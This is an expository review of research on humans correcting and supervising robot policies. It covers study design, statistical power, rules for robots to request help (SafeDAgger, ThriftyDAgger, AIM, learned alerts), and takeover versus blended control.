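The third option is to script the failures. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) told participants that a robot arm was learning from their corrections as it sorted coloured shapes into holes. In fact it followed prepared paths. The researchers set it to succeed in either 25% or 75% of 64 trials and explained the deception afterwards.

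Because the robot followed a script, the researchers knew what it would have done on every trial and could count the failures that people did not correct and the corrections that the robot did not need. This is difficult with a learned policy, because once the operator intervenes, researchers can't see whether the robot would have recovered on its own. In simulation, they can restart the robot from a saved moment. Jiang and colleagues, who studied when a four-legged robot should ask for help, replayed 40 such moments with and without human help.

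Scripting has two drawbacks. Participants may stop believing that the robot is learning if it never improves over 64 trials. Scripting also limits the failures to those the researchers thought of. In half of Wang and colleagues' scripted failures, the robot put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it missed the holes completely. A learned policy can also hesitate, grip an object badly or get stuck.

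### How often the robot should fail

When a robot fails often, operators make many corrections per hour. The vision-language-action model in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded on its own so rarely that almost every trial needed the operator. This is useful for comparing ways to steer the robot, but operators spend little time just watching it, which is most of the job when the policy is better.

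A reliable robot produces few failures for participants to correct. If a robot fails in 10% of trials and each participant supervises 20, the average participant sees two failures, and about 12% see none (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). If it fails in one of every hundred one-minute tasks, observing 20 failures takes more than 33 hours on average. Researchers therefore have to use a robot that fails more often than one in service would, so their results provide little evidence about attention over a long, uneventful shift.

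The robot's failure rate also affects how precisely a study can measure missed failures and needless corrections. If each participant sees 64 trials and the robot succeeds in 75% of them, there are 16 failures to catch and 48 successes to leave alone. One missed failure then changes a participant's miss rate by more than six percentage points, while one needless correction changes their rate of needless corrections by about two.

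The robot's failure rate can also affect the results. Wang and colleagues found that people corrected the more competent robot earlier, so comparing two methods on robots of different reliability would mix the effect of the method with the effect of reliability. Researchers should match failure rates when comparing methods and vary them deliberately when studying reliability.

### The same people or different people

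In a within-subject comparison, every participant uses every method. If someone tends to give high workload ratings, that tendency affects their rating of each method and cancels out when researchers subtract one rating from another. In a between-subject comparison, each participant uses only one method, so differences between people add noise to the result.

Between-subject designs are necessary when experiencing the first condition would bias responses to the second. A person who has just watched a robot fail three times out of four would expect little from a robot that succeeds three times out of four. Wang and colleagues combined these two success rates with three styles of movement and assigned ten different people to each of the six combinations.

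Smith and colleagues used a mixed design. All 14 participants used both correction methods, but each worked on only one of the two tasks, cupboard or almond scooping. The comparison of methods therefore uses all 14 people, while any comparison of the tasks is between two small groups.

### Practice, order and blinding

Without practice, participants learn the controls while using the first method, which can worsen its results. Smith and colleagues' participants tried the controller, then did the task twice by teleoperation alone and twice with each correction method. Korkmaz and Bıyık first showed participants three runs of the robot's initial policy, which gave them some idea of what it could do. Such a preview matters in studies of when people correct the robot. In Wang and colleagues' study, people missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, even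 after a tutorial with examples of success and failure.

Practice does not remove order effects, so researchers also vary the order, which is called counterbalancing. Suppose people rate whichever method they use second as six points easier. If everyone uses takeover first and blending second, blending gains six points just from the order. If half the participants use the opposite order, takeover gains six points in that half, and the two effects cancel when the methods' average ratings are compared.

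Two methods have two possible orders, three have six and four have 24. Drawing orders at random, as Jiang and colleagues did for three conditions and 20 people, balances them only roughly. Counterbalancing also fails if the methods affect each other unequally, for instance if blending teaches habits that hurt takeover but takeover teaches nothing that affects blending. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the first method each person used, but the check is weak because it turns the study into a between-subject comparison.

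Zhou and colleagues hid the name of the active method from participants, which kept them from favouring whichever one sounded more advanced. Participants had three minutes to warm up in each new environment. But anyone who doesn't know whether the joystick will replace the policy's commands or mix with them has to find out during the trial, and this learning affects the results. Giving each method a neutral label and letting participants practise with each one would prevent most of the bias without requiring them to learn this during the trial.

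### Novices, trained operators or the authors

Novices are easy to recruit and have no stake in the result. Testing with them shows whether a method works for people who have barely used a robot, but much of their difficulty may come from the controller. Smith and colleagues excluded one person who had given the maximum rating on both questions about robotics experience. The remaining 14 participants rated their experience of controlling robot arms at 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 5.

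Trained operators more closely resemble the people who collect corrections professionally, but their habits may favour the method they already know. One of Zhou and colleagues' expert users, a man with quadriplegia and long experience of robot arms, preferred plain teleoperation to all three shared-control methods. He had received no training with the shared-control methods, so his preference could reflect either the methods themselves or his unfamiliarity with them.

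Researchers often operate the robot themselves because the experiments take a long time. Two of the authors operated the real arm for Smith and colleagues' main experiment, which took 300 episodes (five rounds of 15 for each method on each of two tasks). Each volunteer did only 20. But authors know which method they hope will win and cannot be blinded to one they built, so they may unintentionally correct more carefully when using it.

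A comparison of authors with novices is confounded if the two groups use different input devices. On the real arm, Smith and colleagues' demonstrators used a virtual-reality controller, while the novice participants used a 3D mouse. The novices' corrections improved the policies less, and the device may account for part of that gap.

### Instructions and pay

Wang and colleagues asked participants to correct the robot whenever and however they saw fit, and Korkmaz and Bıyık gave no instructions on how often to intervene. A study of when people choose to intervene needs this freedom, but in a comparison of methods it adds noise, because one participant steps in at the first wobble and another waits for a collision. A fixed rule, such as "intervene when you think the robot will not finish alone", makes participants more consistent with one another but largely determines when they intervene.

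Instructions matter even more when there is a secondary task. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) reports that people asked to do both tasks as well as they could ignored the secondary task or answered at random so that they could concentrate on driving. The researchers therefore told their 24 participants to prioritize the secondary task and drive the robot only as much as the workload allowed.

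*An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation* (2021), a study of a robotic wheelchair, used a stricter rule. If participants responded correctly to fewer than 75% of the malfunctions shown on a tablet, the wheelchair stopped until they did better. This keeps people working on both tasks, but neglecting the tablet lengthens the drive, so driving time no longer measures driving performance alone.

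Pay can also affect how readily participants intervene. Wang and colleagues promised a bonus for each successful trial, then paid everyone the maximum. The promise encourages effort, but it also gives participants a reason to intervene when in doubt, since the only downside of a needless correction is the effort it takes. Fixed pay avoids that incentive but may produce less careful work.

### A simulation that waits or a robot that keeps moving

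A simulation can pause until the operator presses a key, as in the peg task from the ThriftyDAgger paper. Pausing removes differences in reaction time and makes it easy to count the actions a correction needs. It also removes most of the time pressure and prevents late corrections, which are one of the main ways people fail at this job.

When the robot keeps moving, the study includes both, and the researchers have to set a time limit. Zhou and colleagues allowed 30 seconds in simulation and 50 on the real arm, and ended a real trial immediately if an object fell over. The limit can determine the result of the comparison. In a separate simulated test with expert operation, teleoperation completed 47% of subtasks within the standard 12-second limit and 87% when given three times as long. A short limit therefore penalizes the slower method in its success rate as well as its completion time.

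### Simulated operators

A program can stand in for the operator, which avoids operator fatigue and the expense of paying participants. Jiang and colleagues used records from 27 people to fit separate models for novices and experts, predicting where each group would send a robot that needed help. They then ran 100 simulated missions. That is enough to compare many versions of a system and discard the poor ones before testing with people.

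Simulated operators have no workload, and their behaviour is only as realistic as the assumptions behind it. When Jiang and colleagues used simulated experts that responded immediately, learned alerts reduced the mean recovery time from 70.5 seconds to 29.1. With real people, the reduction was three seconds and inconclusive. The two environments also differed, so the difference in operators may explain only part of the gap.

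Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations gave their learning method an advantage over the competing methods. The method assumes that people intervene when their own action would be sufficiently better than the one they expect from the robot, and the simulated operator followed the same rule. The researchers also adjusted the simulated operator to intervene less than 30% of the time, whereas their human participants intervened 30% to 40% of the time. Their study with people was a necessary check because it tested how well the rule predicted real interventions.

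### The main designs side by side

| Study | Participants | Comparison | State of the policy | Length | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 14 novices | Within-subject for method, between-subject for task | Frozen at two stages | 20 trials in a two-hour session | Completion time, intervention steps, weighted NASA-TLX, opinion scales |
| Zhou and colleagues | 14 in simulation, 13 of them on a real arm | Within-subject, four methods | Frozen | 48 trials of at most 30 or 50 seconds | Success, completion time, intervention share, raw NASA-TLX, preference |
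| Jiang and colleagues | 20, mostly novices | Within-subject, three alert conditions | Frozen alert program, conventional navigation | Three 10-minute sessions | Area explored, alerts, recovery time, NASA-TLX, trust |
| Wang and colleagues | 60 | Between-subject, six groups of ten | Scripted, presented as learning | 64 trials | Timing, missed and unnecessary corrections, precision, effort |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | 10 | Within-subject, two retraining schedules | Retrained during the session | 15 supervised attempts | Accuracy of predicted interventions, ratings of the policy |
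| Chen and colleagues | 6 | Within-subject, six conditions | Program rewritten during the session | Two tasks in each condition | Number of corrections, success, task progress |

### How many participants a study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. For a within-subject comparison of two methods, the calculation starts with each person's difference between the two. The effect size d is the mean of those differences divided by their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary from person to person. The number of participants needed is approximately

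n = (2.80 / d)² + 2

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk, and 0.84, for the 80% power. The extra 2 allows for estimating the standard deviation from a small sample. For an effect of 0.5, the formula gives 31.4 + 2, so the study needs 34 people. For an effect of 0.8, it gives about 14.

A study of 14 people is therefore likely to detect only a large effect. If the true effect size is 0.5, the study has about a 40% chance of detecting it.

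In Zhou and colleagues' study, most standard deviations of the NASA-TLX workload scores were close to 18 points. If people's scores for two methods have a correlation of 0.5, the differences between them also have a standard deviation of 18. A study with 14 people can then reliably detect a difference of about 14 points out of 100, and a study with 34 people can detect a difference of about 9. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the differences drops to about 11, and 14 people are enough to detect a 9-point difference.

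Between-subject comparisons need far more people than within-subject ones. Detecting the same 9-point difference takes 128 people, 64 in each group, instead of the 34 needed within subjects at a correlation of 0.5. Wang and colleagues had 30 people per group when they compared the two success rates across all movement styles, which gives 80% power to detect an effect size of about 0.74. Comparing two of their groups of ten with the same power requires an effect size of about 1.3. They acknowledge that low power may explain some of their non-significant results.

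#### Extra trials do not replace extra people

Wang and colleagues' participants gave about 1,950 corrections, and the analysis of timing treated each one as independent. But corrections from the same cautious person resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between corrections from one person and m is the number per person, the information in the sample shrinks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 32.5 corrections per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 7.3, so 1,950 corrections carry about as much information as 267 independent ones. The paper notes that its assumption may have overstated the evidence. Its analysis of missed and unnecessary corrections used one rate per person, so it does not have this problem.

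A study with very few participants can reach statistical significance only if they agree almost perfectly. With six people, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a standard two-sided rank test on paired differences gives a p-value below 5% only if all six change in the same direction. The probability of that by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%.

The study also needs enough test runs of each robot policy. Smith and colleagues tested each real-world policy in 20 runs. In the final cupboard comparison, the blended method's policy succeeded 14 times and the other policy 8 times. A 95% interval for that 30-point difference runs from about zero to more than 50 points. With 100 runs each and the same success rates, it would narrow to roughly 17 to 43 points. The blended method was ahead in every round of both real-world tasks, so their case does not depend on this one comparison.

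### What a null result means

Suppose that 14 people rate blending four points less demanding than takeover on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 18. The standard error is 18 / √14, or 4.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points less demanding to 6 points more. The result is not significant, but reporting "no effect on workload" would hide that the interval includes both equal workload and a reduction that any operator would notice.

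Bayes factors can provide evidence for the absence of an effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. Smith and colleagues treated values above 3 as evidence for an effect, values below 1/3 as evidence against one, and values in between as inconclusive. Their Bayes factor for workload was 0.54, which is inconclusive. Someone who had thought an effect 50% likely before seeing the data would now think it 35% likely (0.54 / 1.54).

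For the participants' ratings of smoothness, the Bayes factor was 0.26, which lowers the same starting probability from 50% to 21%. This does count as evidence against an effect under the study's rule, but only moderate evidence. The Bayes factor also depends on what size of effect the analysis treated as plausible, since data that are evidence against a large effect may provide little evidence about a small one.

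To show that two methods are about equally demanding, researchers must choose the largest difference that would not matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. If the standard deviation of the differences is 18 and the methods really are equal, a study needs about 30 people for 80% power with a margin of 10 points, and about 110 with a margin of 5. None of the studies in the table has enough people for the 5-point margin.

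Another mistake is to conclude that two methods differ because only one of them differs significantly from a baseline. In Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks, an adaptive form of blending had a significantly higher success rate than teleoperation (p = 0.015), while the comparison between takeover and teleoperation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067). These results do not show that adaptive blending was better than takeover, which would require a direct test between the two.

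### A protocol for comparing two correction methods

Suppose a team wants to know whether blending is less demanding than takeover when people correct the cupboard robot. Before recruiting anyone, the team chooses the raw NASA-TLX score as its main measure and decides that a 9-point difference would matter. Assuming a standard deviation of 18 for the differences, it needs 34 people. It recruits 36 novices to allow for two dropouts and to form four groups of nine.

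The team freezes a policy that succeeds about half the time without help. It runs the policy without intervention five times from each of 40 starting positions, then splits the positions into two lists of 20 with the same overall success rate. Each participant uses one method on one list and the other method on the other list. Four groups of participants cover both orders of the methods and both pairings of method and list. Both methods use the same controller, time limit and smoothing at the start of an intervention. Smith and colleagues matched the smoothing so that it could not explain the effect of blending.

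Each session takes about two hours:

1. The participant watches four unaided runs, two successful and two failed, and practises moving the arm.
2. The experimenter reads a fixed instruction: get the can into the cupboard, and step in when the robot seems unlikely to manage alone. Pay does not depend on success.
3. The participant practises the first method, labelled only "mode 1", until they complete two trials without advice. The experimenter explains how the arm will respond to the controller but not which method is new.
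4. The participant supervises 15 trials of up to 90 seconds on a robot that does not pause, then fills in the questionnaire. About seven or eight of these trials would fail without help.
5. In five more trials, the participant also answers spoken messages and gives them priority. Slower or less successful robot work in these trials shows how much attention the method needs, and the extra job cannot affect the questionnaire, which is already complete.
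6. After a break, the participant repeats steps 3 to 5 with the second method and the other list.

For the main analysis, the team calculates the difference between the methods for each person and reports the mean difference with its 95% interval. The team also checks whether the order of the methods affected the result, and counts the operator's work in failed trials as well as successful ones. Success, completion time, intervention share and performance with the messages are secondary measures. The team corrects for testing all four, because four independent tests would otherwise have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

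With 36 people, the interval extends about 6 points on either side of the mean. If blending scores 8 points lower on workload on average, the interval runs from a 2-point to a 14-point reduction. The team can then conclude that blending lowers workload, though perhaps by less than the 9 points it hoped for. If the average reduction is 2 points, the interval runs from an 8-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The team can then rule out a 9-point reduction, but it cannot conclude that the methods are equally demanding.

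## Whether the operator or the robot decides when help is needed

Robot gating frees the operator from constant watching only if the software can detect when the robot needs help. It must do this before the robot fails, when nobody can be sure that it will. Every rule for calling the operator therefore relies on something easier to estimate, such as how unfamiliar the situation is. The choice of rule affects how often the robot interrupts the operator and which failures the software misses.

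### Rules for asking for help

#### Predicted disagreement with the operator

SafeDAgger's rule comes from Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In a racing simulator, a policy steered a car from camera images, and a second network looked at the same image and predicted whether the policy's steering would be far from the expert's. The expert drove whenever the network predicted

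‖π(image) − π*(image)‖² > τ

where π is the policy's steering angle, π* is the expert's and τ is a fixed threshold. The system needs a prediction because it doesn't know the expert's angle while the policy is driving. The comparison ignored braking, so a policy that steered like the expert but failed to brake would have counted as safe. The expert was a program with access to the exact state of the simulation, so the experiment took up no driver's time.

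If the predicted difference stays close to SafeDAgger's threshold, control can pass back and forth at every step. LazyDAgger avoids this by setting a second, lower threshold that the actual difference must fall below before the robot resumes. If the thresholds are 10 and 2.5 millimetres, a difference that varies between 9 and 11 causes one intervention instead of many.

However, disagreement between a robot and its operator does not reliably indicate danger. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al.) argues that the two can safely take different routes through open space, while a small difference can ruin a grasp.

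#### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger replaces predicted disagreement with estimates of novelty and risk. To estimate novelty, it trains five copies of the policy on different random samples of the operator's data. The copies' outputs tend to be similar in situations like those in the data and to differ elsewhere, so their variance measures how unfamiliar a situation is. To estimate risk, it uses a separate network to predict the probability that the robot will complete the task from its current position, giving slightly less credit for later success. Risk is 1 minus that prediction.

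The system calls the operator if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. When the ring is stuck against the side of the peg, for example, the situation may be familiar but the chance of success is low. Novelty takes precedence because the risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar situations. With either check removed, the final policy succeeded in 49 of 100 runs of the peg task, compared with 73 when the system used both.

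The operator sets a budget for requests instead of choosing the thresholds. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the value that 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. The rule for handing control back to the robot is stricter, because the risk must be below the median risk of its past situations. This helps explain why ThriftyDAgger's interventions were few but long.

#### A learned imitation of intervention

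Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) object in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* that novelty does not always match what would worry a supervisor. In one of their simulated drives, the variance between policies stayed low when a car ahead swerved, and rose on a curve that the robot could already handle.

AIM learns a score for how likely the expert is to intervene. The expert first supervises one or two drives, deciding when to take over. A network then learns from the recorded situations to give a score of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to policy actions that differ too much from the expert's. It also learns to raise the scores of situations that tend to lead to high-scoring ones, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot asks for help when its planned action scores above a threshold that about 5% of its recorded situations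 exceed.

Each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time. The final AIM policy succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, 61% for HG-DAgger and 84% for the expert. Cai and colleagues counted every step of human-gated driving as expert time, because the expert has to watch throughout, but counted only the expert's own actions under robot gating. HG-DAgger therefore stopped after 2,000 steps of driving, about 900 of them by the expert, while AIM had 7,700 steps, including 1,900 by the expert, so the AIM policy had about twice as many expert actions to learn from. This count is fair if the expert can ignore the robot between calls. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger doesn't depend on that assumption, because both methods were robot-gated and used about the same number of expert actions.

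No people took part. A trained network acted as the expert, and in the human-gated drives it intervened whenever its action differed from the policy's by more than a fixed amount. AIM thus learned to imitate another disagreement rule, and no one has yet tested whether it can imitate a person's decisions.

#### Expected usefulness of help

A robot may be stuck in a place where the operator can't help either. In their study of the four-legged robot, Jiang and colleagues trained a network to compare the long-term value of carrying on with that of sending an alert. It learned from 134 simulated exploration missions, with rewards based on how much new ground the robot covered. Ordinary progress earned 1 point. If an alert led to human help and then to progress, the reward was

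1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is the increase in explored area. Since Δ is positive in this case, the reward is between 6 and 11. Help without progress cost a point, as did an unanswered alert when the robot managed alone. An unanswered alert earned a point if the robot remained stuck.

The network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. These predictions improved what the network learned about each situation but did not trigger alerts directly. In the user study, most alerts came when the network predicted little progress without help, and alerts were more frequent when it predicted a large benefit from help.

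The reward counts all progress after an intervention as a benefit of the help, even if the robot would have recovered unaided. The replays of 40 simulated moments with and without help addressed this concern, and the robot covered an average of 7.7 square metres more with help (95% interval 6.5 to 9.0). A rule of this kind might still not alert the operator to a stuck robot if help had rarely worked in similar places. That avoids a pointless interruption, but someone responsible for the robot might want to know it is stuck.

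### The ThriftyDAgger user study

In 2021, Hoque and colleagues had ten people, aged 18 to 37, supervise three simulated robots that ran small-network policies on the peg task. Each participant used all four methods in random order, with 350 timesteps per method. At each timestep, the participant could command one robot while the others continued on their own or waited for help.

In the robot-gated conditions, a chime told participants to leave the card-matching game and switch screens when a robot needed help. Robots that requested help at the same time waited in a queue, and participants returned to the game only when the queue was empty. In the human-gated condition, HG-DAgger, participants did not play the game. They watched all three robots on video and intervened whenever they thought it would increase the number of successes.

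The table gives means per session. Successes are for all three robots together, and idle time is per robot.

| Measure | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Operator actions | 198.0 | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Robot actions | 834.4 | 700.7 | 719.2 | 793.2 |
| Task successes | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | No game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
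| Idle timesteps | Not reported | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |
| Time controlling a robot (seconds) | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Length of session (seconds) | 793 | 613 | 610 | 626 |

ThriftyDAgger produced 80% more successes than the next best methods and 58% more card pairs than LazyDAgger. Although only ten people took part, the difference in successes is large compared with the standard deviations, which were about 2. ThriftyDAgger also needed the fewest interventions and the fewest operator actions, so its burden is the lowest under the formula no matter how long a switch takes. Per success, participants performed about 20 actions with ThriftyDAgger, 39 with HG-DAgger, 43 with LazyDAgger and 78 with SafeDAgger.

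#### Did it reduce the burden on the operator?

The card scores support the claim when ThriftyDAgger is compared with the other robot-gated methods. Participants had about 260 seconds free from controlling robots with ThriftyDAgger and 194 with LazyDAgger, and they found 7.6 and 6.5 pairs of cards per free minute, respectively. At LazyDAgger's rate, they would have found about 28 pairs in ThriftyDAgger's free time instead of 33. More than half of ThriftyDAgger's 12-pair advantage therefore came from the extra free time, and the rest came from faster play, perhaps because there were fewer interruptions.

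The comparison with human gating is weaker. Participants using HG-DAgger also spent about 260 seconds not controlling a robot. They had to watch during that time, but they had no card game, so the study didn't measure how much of it they could have used for something else. If they had been given the cards, a participant who looked up every few seconds might have found a fair number of pairs and missed few failures, or might have done badly at both.

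The difference in control time is also partly an artefact of the simulation, which ran more slowly in the human-gated condition because it had to draw three robots at once. Each operator action took 2.7 seconds in that condition, compared with 2.0 with ThriftyDAgger. At the faster rate, HG-DAgger's 198 actions would have taken about 400 seconds instead of 533, and its gap to ThriftyDAgger would shrink from 167 seconds to under 40. Some of the extra time per action may have been hesitation, which would be a real drawback of human gating, but we can't separate hesitation from the simulation's slowness using these data. Participants also had unequal practice, completing a whole episode with the robot-gated interface but only exploring the human-gated one for a few minutes.

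Participants rated mental demand and frustration higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than for the other two methods. They gave the ratings after all four sessions, so they could remember which methods had gone well. With SafeDAgger, they were frustrated partly because the robots' frequent calls kept them from making progress in the card game. They also felt that the robots kept asking for help in nearly identical situations.

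The HG-DAgger sessions had no card game, but that probably doesn't explain the high ratings for human gating, since a second job would normally make a session more demanding. Participants said keeping track of all three robots was cumbersome. The ratings are therefore reasonable evidence that watching three robots is hard, but little evidence about how hard it is to watch one.

### Learned alerts on a four-legged robot

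Later work has not repeated this comparison with both people and a modern learned policy. AIM's experiments had no human operators, and the robot in the study by Jiang and colleagues used conventional navigation software. Unlike in the card-game study, participants in that study had the same second job in every condition and filled out a questionnaire after each one.

Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area with obstacles and narrow passages. They followed it on a map while checking its labels for objects in photographs. They could help the robot by placing a waypoint, which it went to before it resumed exploring. Each participant completed three ten-minute sessions in random order, one with no alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with learned alerts. The fixed rule sent an alert if the robot had moved less than 4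 centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or if the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. Participants decided whether to help when they received an alert.

| Measure (mean) | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored per alert (m²) | None | 49.8 | 73.1 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
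| Recovery time (seconds) | None | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Usefulness of alerts | None | 5.21 | 5.29 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored significantly more than in either of the other conditions, and participants reported significantly lower workload. Neither trust nor the perceived usefulness of alerts differed significantly, so participants did not seem to notice that the learned alerts were better timed. Jiang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the fixed rule slightly more because it responded to things they could see, such as a robot standing still.

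The learned program mainly reduced the number of unsuccessful alerts. The fixed rule produced about eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts per session, while the learned program produced about seven successful and four unsuccessful. These are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the mean number of alerts by the success rate.

The study's measure of success may exaggerate this improvement. An alert counts as successful only if the robot makes progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The fixed rule sent an alert every 35 seconds on average and the learned program every 56, so the learned program's alerts had more time to succeed. The study also measures recovery time from the alert, which leaves out the 10 seconds or more that the fixed rule waits before sending one. If the learned program sent alerts earlier, the measured recovery time would not reflect that.

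### Why supervision without alerts was the most demanding

Workload was highest in the condition without alerts, 12 points above the condition with learned alerts. Participants said they found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and the photographs, and that alerts helped most when they were busy. Without alerts, they had to decide repeatedly whether to look away from a photograph. Someone who checks the map every ten seconds makes 60 checks in a session, and most of them show that the robot is doing fine. Answering 11 alerts requires far fewer switches of attention, provided the person trusts the robot to alert them when it needs help.

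Research on sustained attention, or vigilance, helps explain why checking is tiring even when nothing happens. The watcher has to stay ready for an event without any signal that it is coming. In Norman Mackworth's clock test from the 1940s, people watched a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews reviewed later experiments and concluded that people doing such tasks are working hard, rather than bored and underworked, partly because participants gave the tasks high workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

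Mackworth's findings on vigilance only partly fit the Spot study. Its sessions lasted ten minutes, too short for much of the decline that Mackworth found, and participants had plenty to do. Divided attention is a more likely explanation for their ratings. Declining vigilance would matter more for an operator who watches a reliable robot for a whole shift, with hours between failures.

Relief at the robot's better results is unlikely to be the main reason for the lower workload ratings. Compared with no alerts, the fixed rule increased the explored area by only 27 square metres but lowered mean workload by 7.8 points. The learned alerts added another 82 square metres but lowered workload by only another 4.3 points. If people had been rating the robot's success, workload should have fallen more where the explored area grew more. The study reports no significance test for workload between the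 fixed rule and no alerts, so it is less certain that fixed-rule alerts reduce workload than that learned ones do.

### The case for letting the operator decide

A system that calls for help can spare the operator from watching only if it rarely misses a failure. The older rules fell well short of this in experiments with one robot. In the fabric-folding experiment by Hoque and colleagues, the robot called for help when it predicted disagreement, and a person was ready to respond. Five of the 20 runs failed because the robot never asked for help when it should have, three with SafeDAgger's version and two with LazyDAgger's. Another five SafeDAgger runs reached the limit of 15 actions because the robot took control back too early and then made too little progress.

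ThriftyDAgger was much better, but the robot still failed less often with human gating. During training on the peg task, block stacking and a real cable-routing task, the human-gated robot failed in 1 of 228 episodes, while the robot using ThriftyDAgger failed in 21 of 227 (9%). Some of those 21 episodes may have run out of time even though the robot called for help when it needed to. The operator was also skilled and had only one robot to watch, which is the best case for human gating. With three robots and ordinary participants, the human-gated method, HG-DAgger, had just over half as many successes as ThriftyDAgger.

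Lowering the threshold for asking for help reduces missed failures but increases unnecessary calls. This trade-off gets worse as the robot improves. Suppose a detector checks the robot once a minute, catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the minutes without a failure. If the robot fails in 10% of minutes, two thirds of the calls are necessary. If it fails in 2%, only about a quarter are (0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 correct calls per minute, compared with 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 false ones), even though the detector is just as accurate. The operator may then start to ignore calls because most of them are unnecessary.

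Even a necessary call can come at a bad moment. In the card game, participants had to stop whatever they were doing at the chime, whereas a person who decides when to intervene can finish a thought first or step in early before a busy stretch. None of the rules above takes into account what the operator is doing. Jiang and colleagues estimate how useful help will be partly from the operator's past interventions, but not from how busy the operator is at that moment.

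An operator may also see trouble that the software cannot detect, such as a cracked cup or a person walking toward the robot. When even one failure would be serious, someone may have to watch the robot anyway. Robot gating then loses its main advantage, which is freeing the operator from monitoring, and still adds interruptions.

### When either side can take the initiative

In mixed-initiative control, either the operator or the robot can take control or give it up during the task. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, but they reversed the usual roles, so the person drove and the robot intervened. Participants steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake, a grid of 64 squares with holes and slippery patches. They identified slippery squares correctly 90% of the time in clear areas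 but only 40% in fog, while the robot was right 75% of the time everywhere.

In the first study, 30 people played two rounds with each of five versions of the robot. One version never intervened. The other four intervened when they predicted that the person's move would lead to danger or a long detour. They either blocked the move or replaced it with their own, with or without an explanation, and allowed the original move if the person insisted. Teams scored highest when the robot replaced the move, and explanations made no significant difference. Yet most participants ranked the robot that replaced moves without explanation as their least favourite, and the one that blocked moves and explained why as their favourite.

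For the second study, Natarajan and colleagues built a robot that estimated how willing each person was to accept its interventions. The robot updated this estimate each time the person accepted or resisted an intervention, and used it to decide when and how to intervene next. Among 28 new participants, teams scored higher with this robot than with the fixed versions, and 17 of the 25 people in the analysis liked it best. A third robot, designed to harm the team, came last, which shows that adapting to the person helps only if the robot has the right goal.

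These results suggest that task success alone is not enough to judge an intervention rule, since people may switch off a system that performs well but keeps overruling them. But both studies had low statistical power, which the researchers calculated as 37% for the comparison of scores in the first and 58% for the comparison of preferences in the second. They also used a statistical test designed for separate groups of people, although every participant tried every version. They measured trust and liking but not workload, so a participant's favourite robot may not have been the least tiring to work with.

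## Full takeover, blended control and other ways to give a correction

Full takeover replaces the policy's command with the operator's, while blended control combines the two so that the operator can correct the policy's mistakes and leave the rest to the policy. Operators can also push the arm by hand, shift its planned path or tell the robot what to do differently. These methods require different amounts of effort and skill.

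### The blending equation

Takeover and blending are both cases of one equation:

a = α · a_policy + (1 − α) · a_human

Here a_policy is the movement the policy outputs for the next step, a_human is the movement the operator commands, and a is the movement the robot makes. The policy's share of control, α, is between 0 and 1. When the operator gives no input, α is 1 and the policy controls the robot alone.

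Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for setting α during an intervention. Takeover sets it to 0, and a fixed half-and-half blend sets it to 0.5. An agreement-weighted blend calculates it from the angle θ between the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the operator and the policy command the same direction (cos θ = 1), the policy keeps 99.8% of the control. They share control equally when their commands are at right angles (cos θ = 0), and the operator gets 99.8% when the commands are in opposite directions (cos θ = −1).

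Suppose the policy proposes moving the gripper 10 mm to the right, and the operator also commands a 10 mm movement. The table shows what the robot does, depending on the direction of the operator's command.

| Operator's command | Angle | Takeover | Fixed blend | Agreement-weighted blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm right | 0° | 10 right | 10 right | 10 right |
| 5 right, 8.7 forward | 60° | 5 right, 8.7 forward | 7.5 right, 4.3 forward | 9.8 right, 0.4 forward |
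| 10 forward | 90° | 10 forward | 5 right, 5 forward | 5 right, 5 forward |
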